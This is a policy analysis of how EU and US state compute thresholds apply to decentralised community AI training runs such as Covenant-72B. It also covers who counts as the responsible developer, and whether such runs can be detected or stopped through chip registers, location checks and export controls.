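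Epoch AI expects frontier companies to keep building datacentres, which are more efficient than training over the internet, and to leave internet training to smaller firms. It expects those firms not to fall very far behind, because chips and training methods keep improving. But the large companies benefit from the same improvements, so smaller firms will be able to train better models each year without necessarily getting closer to the frontier.

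## What compute thresholds measure and who answers for a shared run

As community-driven runs grow, they approach the amounts of compute at which developers take on legal duties. The European Union and three American states use training compute to decide which models to regulate. Their thresholds are based on the total number of operations that went into a model, so spreading a run over several countries doesn't lower the count. Who has to comply is less clear when dozens of independent owners trained the model together.

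### A model's total and a cluster's speed

A compute threshold can apply to a model, as a total in FLOP, or to a cluster of machines, as a speed in FLOP per second. The cluster threshold applies whatever the owner does with the machines.

US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set one threshold for training runs and another for computing clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that developers had to report training above a certain amount of compute. Cloud providers had to report clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second and had network bandwidth above 100 Gb/s. Both duties ended when the order was revoked in January 2025.

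Reaching 10²⁰ FLOP per second takes about 100,000 H100s. Running at 40% of its theoretical speed, such a cluster performs 10²⁵ FLOP in three days. A cluster a tenth the size would take a month to do the same work, but the cluster threshold would not have applied to it.

Community-driven runs would have stayed far below that threshold. An average of 16.9 peers contributed to each round of Covenant-72B, with a combined theoretical speed of about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, roughly 1/330 of the threshold. Adding thousands of peers would not have put the run over the threshold, because their internet connections were much slower than 100 Gb/s.

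For a company with several datacentres, the answer depends on what counts as one cluster. Suppose it has 150,000 H100s, split equally between two buildings joined by fast fibre. Together they exceed 10²⁰ FLOP per second, but neither building does alone. Ansari doesn't say whether the order required a cluster's machines to be at one site, which would have settled this case. A threshold on the total compute used to train a model avoids the problem.

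### The EU's two thresholds

The EU AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models, which can perform many different tasks, and has stricter rules for those with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the law as it stood in July 2026, a general-purpose model counts as having systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP meets this condition.

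The Act does not set an amount of compute at which a model becomes general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest 10²³ FLOP as an indicative threshold for models that can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even at 10²⁴ FLOP, and an unusually versatile model may be general-purpose below 10²³.

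The Commission published the text in July 2025 and formally enacted it in November, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025). The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission's reading matters because the Commission enforces these rules and has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

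The higher threshold may change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold despite calls from experts and governments. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year.

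The Commission can also place a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP in the stricter group. The criteria, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, and compute.

### Adding up the work of many machines

Kryś and colleagues warn that a developer could divide a run into smaller workloads at different cloud providers to avoid a compute threshold. This might hide the run, but it would not reduce the total that the law counts. When someone makes a model by averaging or merging sets of weights, the European Commission includes the compute that went into all of them, so the total for a DiLoCo run includes the compute used by every replica.

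The European Commission accepts two ways of estimating total training compute, and both work for a shared run. The first is the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, which the organiser can apply without knowing anything about the peers' machines. The second multiplies the number of chips by the time they run, their theoretical speed and the share of that speed they achieve. If the number of chips changes, the developer calculates each period separately and adds up the results.

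Suppose ten peers train for 30 days and twenty for the next 30, each achieving 3.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about the speed of a Covenant-72B peer. The run uses 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP in the first period and 2.0 × 10²³ in the second, for a total of 3.0 × 10²³. The guidelines allow an error of 30% either way.

They don't mention updates that peers submit but the run never uses. In Covenant-72B, an average of 24.4 peers submitted updates each round, and the system used those from 16.9 of them. If the unused updates took as much compute as the others, counting them would raise the total by 44%, from 4.8 × 10²³ to 6.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

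For the lower threshold, the European Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to changes in the parameters, which seems to leave out unused updates. For the higher threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, it counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate training text that the developer then discarded, because the developer had to generate many samples to select the best ones. The same argument could cover unused updates, since a validator also picks the best from a larger pool. If it does, a run whose used updates came to 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could pass the higher threshold once the unused ones are counted.

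By the same rule, the compute that volunteers' machines use to generate answers for reinforcement learning probably counts, including compute spent on answers the trainer discards. Generating answers takes a large part of the compute in a project like INTELLECT-2.

### Exemptions for open-source models

Developers of general-purpose models normally have to write technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Those outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Developers of free and open-source models only have to adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary, unless the model has systemic risk, in which case they have no exemption.

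To qualify, a developer has to publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission rejects licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, or that require a further licence above a certain number of users.

The developer can't charge for the model either. Pluralis's plan for a model whose weights nobody can extract would meet neither condition, since users would pay for access and couldn't download the model. A project could probably pay contributors in tokens and still qualify if it then gave the model away, because the guidelines' examples of forbidden charges all concern users.

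### Later modifications

People who modify an existing model become responsible for it only if they change it significantly. As a rough test, the European Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Covenant-72B, a third is 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is enough to train it on about 370 billion more tokens and far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes.

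If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold. This limit is 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for a normal general-purpose model and 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for one with systemic risk. A modifier who passes the limit has to document only the changes and the new data, but if the original model had systemic risk, the modifier also takes on the stricter duties.

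This test works poorly when many people improve a model in turn, as Bittensor's Teutonic miners do. Suppose a model took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and four unconnected contributors then add 1.5 × 10²⁴ each. The first adds 25% to the existing total, and the last adds 14%. The total reaches 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold for systemic risk, but no contributor has added a third of the existing total.

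The guidelines don't discuss such a chain. The Commission could still ask the underlying question, whether someone significantly changed the model's capabilities or risks, or it could treat contributors to an organised contest as working on the organiser's behalf.

### Three states with the same limit

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's higher threshold. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. Every developer of such a model must publish a short report when releasing it, covering matters such as its intended uses. Developers must also tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risks.

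Stricter duties apply to developers whose revenue, together with that of companies under common control, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and explain in it how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer.

A start-up that organises a community run would almost certainly not face these stricter duties. The leading start-ups of this kind had raised only about $145 million between them by mid-2025. Contributors' revenue would probably not count, because joining a run doesn't give the organiser control of a contributor's company or give the contributor control of the organiser.

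SB 53's definitions and safety duties do not exempt open-source models. Publishing the weights counts as deploying the model, so the developer would have to publish the report. Giving weights to peers during training probably does not count as deployment, because the law excludes access whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original version covered only models that also cost more than $100 million to train, but the final version instead follows California on which models it covers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. This change makes the law easier to apply to volunteers. Renting H100s for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $190 million at the October 2026 market rate, but it is unclear how a court would have priced donated machine time. The state's Department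 of Financial Services can make more detailed rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Illinois became the third state with such a law when it enacted SB 315 in 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template. The Illinois law's main addition is a yearly independent audit for developers above the $500 million revenue limit. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the starting date as January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

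The New York law covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes a similar condition in Illinois, which a developer can meet by doing only part of its work there. A single peer in Chicago might connect a shared run to Illinois, though that is an interpretation.

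California and Illinois count the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial changes. Under SB 53, someone who modifies a frontier model seems to become a frontier developer only if they have also used, or intend to use, enough compute to pass the limit. It is unclear from the text whether they must count the original developer's compute as their own.

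California's definitions may change too. Its Department of Technology must advise by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether and how to update them. It must take into account the views of the open-source community and whether outsiders can check who is covered. The legislature also acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further laws.

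### Who is the provider or developer?

The EU Act holds the "provider" responsible, meaning whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name or trademark. Placing a model on the market means supplying it there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even for free.

According to the European Commission, when a consortium has different people or organisations develop a model for it and then releases the model, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator. The provider may instead be the consortium itself, and the Commission would decide case by case. If a developer uploads a model to someone else's website, the provider is the developer, not the website's owner.

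These examples work well when a company organises the run, as one has in all the large community runs so far. Kryś and colleagues are more concerned about future networks in which no one is obviously accountable. One group might publish the training software, a blockchain program might assign the work, and an anonymous participant might post the finished weights. The guidelines don't define "coordinator", so it could mean the people who started the run, those who control the software or the validators who choose the updates.

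The Act's definition of a provider includes not only companies but any "other body", which could cover an informal group. But a group of volunteers might argue that it released the model outside any commercial activity. A network that pays its contributors in tradable tokens would find that harder to argue.

California defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". The word "initiated" fits an organiser who starts a run that other people's machines carry out. The person must also have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations, and this condition is harder to apply. If 20 peers contribute equally to a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, each has used only 6 × 10²⁴, and the organiser may own no chips.

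The organiser might still have "used" the peers' computing power, much as a company uses machines it rents from a cloud provider. Otherwise a model could exceed the limit without having a frontier developer, which the legislature presumably did not intend. But peers in an open run can leave whenever they like, so the comparison with rented machines is imperfect. The law's definitions don't include "person", so they don't settle whether an informal network could be one.

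The table applies the EU and Californian definitions to everyone involved in a shared run. The coordinator's position under EU law comes from an explicit example in the guidelines, and the other entries are interpretations.

| Party | Provider in the EU? | Frontier developer in California, above 10²⁶ FLOP? |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of the training method or software | Not just for publishing it | Not unless they also started the run |
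| Coordinator | Usually, if the consortium releases the model | Probably, if it "used" the peers' compute |
| Peer | Not for training alone | Not unless it used enough compute itself |
| Whoever releases the weights | Yes, if they also developed the model or had it developed | Not for the release alone |

A peer that holds the whole model could release a copy before the organiser does. It would then have helped to develop the model and been the first to supply it. If it supplied the model commercially and under its own name, it might become the provider in the EU, even though it had done only a small part of the training.

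### Covenant-72B and a run 40 times as large

The rules treat Covenant-72B very differently from a hypothetical community run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would use about 42 times as much compute.

| Threshold | Covenant-72B, 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | Imagined run, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model: 10²³ | 4.8 times the threshold | 200 times |
| EU, systemic risk: 10²⁵ | About 1/21 | Twice |
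| California, New York and Illinois: 10²⁶ | About 1/208 | A fifth |

Covenant-72B is therefore very likely a general-purpose model under EU law. It generates text, and its test scores cover a wide range of subjects. Nothing suggests that it poses systemic risk, since it performs about as well as models from 2023 and 2024. INTELLECT-1, with 6 × 10²² FLOP, fell just short of the lower threshold.

Covenant AI is the most likely provider, because it organised the run and published the weights. This assumes that the release counts as commercial activity, which seems reasonable for a company but is an interpretation. If the licence meets the European Commission's conditions, the provider's only remaining obligations would be the copyright policy and the summary of training data.

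Even those duties may be hard to meet in an open run. Covenant-72B's peers, for example, could add their own text to the training data. The organiser may not know what that text was, let alone whether its owners had objected to its use in training. To comply fully, an organiser would have to forbid extra data or make peers report it.

The EU would presume that a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and the open-source exemption would no longer apply. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which can be before training starts. An organiser can estimate the compute without knowing who will join, because a plan to train a 200-billion-parameter model on 17 trillion tokens already implies about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If too few peers joined and the total stayed below 10²⁵, the compute actually used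 would no longer support the presumption.

The provider could also argue that its model lacks systemic risk because it isn't among the most advanced. This argument would be serious because Grok 4 took about 25 times as much compute in 2025, and the European Commission intends to compare models with the current frontier, using benchmark scores as well as compute. But the provider must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

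If the argument failed, the provider would have to assess the model's risks throughout its life and protect the model and the physical machines from attack. In a run like Covenant-72B, every peer has a complete copy of the weights on a machine the organiser doesn't control. The organiser could require each peer to meet a security standard, but checking this would probably mean approving peers individually, and the run would then no longer be permissionless.

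The organiser might also disappear. Covenant AI, for example, left Bittensor soon after its run. The guidelines don't name a successor for a coordinator that closes down while the model remains in use.

The same run would fall below the compute threshold in the three American states, so none of these laws would treat anyone as its frontier developer. A community run would have to be five times larger before anyone could count as one. In California, someone could count as soon as a run that size began training, because the definition includes people who intend to use that much compute, even if their peers later leave.

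## Whether a run spread over many places can be seen and stopped

A compute threshold achieves little unless regulators learn which runs cross it and can act on that information. According to Ansari, the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' own figures, and none has an independent technical way to check them.

Supporters of compute-based oversight think checks are possible because frontier training needs a lot of specialised hardware in one place. Such a site is hard to hide, governments can restrict who buys the chips, and regulators can use the number of operations as a rough measure of what a model can do. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) adds that the chips come from a concentrated supply chain. It argues that decentralised training directly undermines this bottleneck, since networks of smaller actors could then train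 capable models. The paper proposes such a training method, so its claim may be optimistic. How much of the case for compute-based oversight still holds depends on who owns the machines.

### Several large datacentres are still large

Epoch AI considers compute easy to track whether it sits in a few massive datacentres or in a larger number of big ones joined by dedicated fibre. In its own design for a 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites, the smallest site would draw roughly 300 megawatts. Training the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Ansari, or 150 kilowatts on average, which is one 2,000th as much. The company would also need 23 grid connections and permission to lay 4,800 kilometres of fibre, so spreading the run out would create more records for an authority to find.

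Seeing a datacentre doesn't reveal what it computes. Power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other work such as climate simulation, and Ansari knows of no published study that measures how often a test based on power use would raise a false alarm. In clouds whose operators cooperated, software that also uses data on network traffic and chip activity has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Accuracy falls when a run involves several providers.

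A regulator would therefore need the company's records or an inspection to learn that three datacentres worked on the same model. Organisational training still weakens oversight very little. Inspections take a lot of labour but need no new technology, and the regulator would at least know whom to ask, because every site has an owner with a power contract and assets that a court can reach.

### Community runs happen in public

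A single peer in a community run is much harder to notice, because the power use of one rented server or home gaming computer would not stand out. But a project that wants strangers to join has to tell them about it. Epoch AI identified the main networks and their operators, and estimated how much compute their largest runs had used. Peers joining the Covenant-72B run published the addresses of their online storage on a blockchain, where a regulator could read them as easily as another peer could.

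Covenant-72B's peers appeared on the blockchain only as numbers, so the participants are harder to identify than the run itself. For the open runs that exist now, the difficult questions are therefore who is responsible and how to stop a run if necessary. Neither question has become urgent, because Covenant-72B stayed far below the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

This openness comes from the need to recruit. A group that already controlled enough machines could use the same training methods without announcing anything.

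### Splitting a run below the reporting limits

Kryś and colleagues use the term "compute structuring" for dividing a run among several cloud providers to stay below reporting limits. A regulator would have to discover that the parts belong to the same run before adding up their compute. Training methods that rarely synchronise, such as DiLoCo, make the division more practical.

Kryś and colleagues think providers might detect a run spread over many places from how much data their customers' machines exchange and with which other machines, but only if the providers share information with one another. They are unsure how likely anyone is to attempt such a run, and they describe no actual case. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) concludes from modelling that limiting the capacity of single clusters may not be enough on its own.

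### Whether capabilities spread further

Kryś and colleagues also expect decentralised training to help spread advanced capabilities to more people. Better algorithms, more efficient hardware and distillation (training one model on another's output) would contribute too. They recommend judging decentralised training by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond what people can already do. They think governments may not need to intervene if decentralised models stay well behind the frontier and defences against misuse improve.

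By that standard, current runs add little, because anyone can already download much better open-weight models than Covenant-72B. That would change if companies stopped releasing such models and community projects kept improving.

### The missing off-switch

Some proposals for preventing catastrophes would have governments keep the ability to shut down both the training and the use of a dangerous model. Kryś and colleagues argue that publishing a model's weights doesn't completely remove this ability, because running the model for large numbers of users still takes specialised chips, most of which are in big clusters. A true peer-to-peer network would have no central point at which to intervene, because its peers would admit newcomers, hand out work and combine updates among themselves.

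Covenant-72B already had spare peers to replace those that left, so an authority that removed five peers would at most have slowed the run.

Still, the large runs so far have all depended on particular companies or services.

| Point of control | Example | What action there could do | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Pluralis assigned every machine its layers | End the run | Copies of the model may remain |
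| Validator | In Templar-1B, one validator chose the updates and supplied the official model | Stop new updates from counting | Later versions may share this task |
| Commercial storage | Covenant-72B's peers exchanged updates through Cloudflare | Interrupt the exchange | Doesn't affect the peers' own machines |
| Cloud hosts | Macrocosmos rented all 48 GPUs for Orion-100B | Withdraw the machines | Doesn't reach privately owned machines |
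| Chip supply | Each Covenant-72B peer needed eight B200s | Slow the growth of future runs | Doesn't affect chips already sold |

The most direct way to stop a run is to target its coordinator, which so far has usually been a company that can be identified and located. Blockchains have operators too. Covenant AI's founder claims that Bittensor's co-founder cut off the company's payments and infrastructure. If that is true, one person was able to disrupt a training project in roughly the way that regulators fear is beyond them.

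Shutting down a run achieves less when every peer has a full copy of the model, because each keeps the latest weights and could publish them, and nobody can recall or repair a published model. A model split between peers is easier to stop. In Pluralis's second run, for example, only Pluralis ran the first and last stages, so switching those off would have left contributors with middle layers that are useless by themselves.

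### What the remedies cost

Governments could also act earlier, on the firms that rent out or sell chips. The readiness ratings in the table are Ansari's, except the one for the memory limit.

| Remedy | Readiness | Main cost | Burden on small owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks by cloud firms | Near-term; billing records already exist | Staff time and record-keeping | Proof of identity when renting a lot of compute |
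| Chip register | Near-term | Administration | Reporting purchases and sales |
| Location checks by software | Near-term | Under $1 million over several years | Chips must answer regular signals |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Needs a new rule but no new technology | Registration and monitoring | None for a gaming card; registration for some single servers |
| Export controls | In use | Lost sales and licence applications | Little at home; more for small cloud firms abroad |
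| Meters or off-switches built into chips | Needs research | New chip designs | Owners would depend on someone else's permission |

#### Customer checks

A cloud firm can add up the chip-hours each customer uses and raise a warning at a set fraction of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. This is simple for one firm, but a customer may split its use among several. In 2025, Kryś and colleagues judged that work on such checks was progressing too slowly.

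The United States has since gone further for companies from China and certain other countries. In November 2026 its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued a rule on renting computing power abroad. Its stated purpose is to stop companies from getting round chip restrictions through datacentres in third countries (BIS, 2026). An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a datacentre if it knows the site gives these companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". For an H100, this is its speed in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits per value, or 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800. The limit is therefore about 760 H100s, close to the 750 in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

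The rule matters for decentralised training because it adds up capacity across "linked data centers" that share computing resources or workloads, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). It can also apply to chips that a datacentre installed earlier. But it depends on who the customer is, so a community training run by people from other countries would not trigger it.

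Its legal basis is uncertain as well. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to say its regulations did not cover the sale of computing capacity, and had supported a bill to extend its powers. The rule will affect small cloud firms more than most of their customers. Exporters are expected to keep records of how a datacentre checks its customers' ownership and must treat missing information as a warning sign.

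#### Chip registers and location checks

A register would give each advanced chip an identity and record its owners from manufacture to disposal. Ansari considers this manageable because fewer than two dozen factories could make chips below 14 nanometres in 2023.

Location checks would test whether a chip is at its registered location. A server in a known place would send the chip a coded question and time the reply. Light travels 3,000 kilometres in 10 milliseconds, so a chip whose reply arrives within that time can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. A few dozen servers would be enough, and H100s already contain secure hardware that could answer the questions.

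Congress has moved towards requiring monitoring of exported chips. In March 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none. That version did not require location tracking or remote shut-off, to limit the burden on companies (ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026)). By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to add the act to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. The act would now require exported chips to have location tracking or some other way to monitor the stock, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

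An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia then announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use Nvidia's tracking software. The change of position came amid a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore datacentre company and major Nvidia customer accused of helping to supply China with restricted chips (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

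These tools would help regulators find large stocks of chips and notice smuggling, but they wouldn't show what a chip is being used for. A registered GPU in Texas that trains a shared model would pass every check, so someone would still have to link it to the run. Rahman rates the burden of a register with location checks as low for people who aren't doing distributed training, compared with "extreme" for caps on internet speed. Ansari is more worried about privacy, and cites a warning that oppressive governments could misuse a register.

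#### Limits on memory as well as speed

Proposals for registering clusters usually set a threshold for computing speed. Memory matters too, because it determines how large a model a cluster can hold. One proposed treaty would require registration of any cluster faster than 16 H100s. Rahman therefore suggests adding a memory threshold of 1,280 gigabytes, the total memory of 16 H100s.

Rahman expects this to affect mainly clusters of 17 or more specialised chips and to spare ordinary research machines. It would spare a server with eight H100s, but one with eight B200s exceeds the memory limit, so every peer in Covenant-72B would have had to register. Such a server is also faster than 16 H100s, so its owner would have to register even without the memory limit. Most of Pluralis's contributors have a single card each and would be well below both the memory and speed limits. The burden would fall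 on university groups and small firms, and it would grow as single servers become more powerful.

#### Export controls

Decentralised training needs at least as many chips as centralised training, and often more, because many replicas learn less from the same compute. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect export controls to remain useful. They suggest that controls could also focus more on memory speed and on the links between chips in the same server, which still matter when the servers are far apart.

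Ansari cites an assessment that the American controls have been "mostly successful" despite some smuggling, but the smuggling may be substantial. The office of Senator Mike Rounds refers to reports of at least eight Chinese networks with deals of more than $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information. Honest owners would have almost nothing to do, and Rahman rates the burden of such programmes as very low.

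The cost to chip makers is larger. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region around China in the three months to October 2026, but has told investors to expect no revenue from China. The new rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). The rule will presumably be harder on a small datacentre in Malaysia than on the local branch of a large American company.

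Export controls can't stop people from pooling chips they lawfully own. Only controls inside the chip could do that, such as a licence that expires unless an authority renews it. Ansari cites estimates that these controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. Countries that import chips would also have to accept that a foreign government might be able to switch the chips off.

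### Is governing computing realistic at all?

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, rejects the whole approach. In Ansari's account, Mueller regards AI compute as "just distributed computing", so governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure, which is unrealistic at best.

The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), from Mueller's research group, applies similar reasoning to a worldwide pause in AI development. Every government and computer firm would have to take part, although each would gain by breaking the agreement. Rival states would not want to open their best hardware and software to inspection. If a powerful country were caught cheating, the others could not force it to stop. A pause that worked would involve systematic surveillance of computing everywhere.

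One reply is that oversight of frontier training doesn't need to cover computing in general. A few factories make the chips needed for it, and the new American rule doesn't apply to anyone who rents fewer than several hundred of them. Mueller's description would fit better if ordinary computers could together match frontier training runs, but Epoch AI doesn't expect decentralised runs to do so this decade.

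Ansari also argues that controls don't have to be unbreakable. Nuclear inspectors can't make diverting material physically impossible, but they can make it likely to leave evidence. By the same standard, evasion should cost a company more than compliance, and a state that tampers with its chips should risk discovery.

That answers the technical part of the objection better than the political part. When the Internet Governance Project tried to set up a neutral body to identify who was behind cyberattacks, it found that people knew what needed to be done, but rival states wouldn't commit to it. Better chips would not make states more willing to commit. Ansari also concedes that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least developed.

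Mueller's argument is therefore much stronger against a worldwide ban than against national rules for the largest runs. It also grows stronger each year, because developers need less compute to reach a given level of capability. To keep control of that level, a government would have to keep lowering its compute limits, first to the size of a university cluster and eventually to that of home computers.
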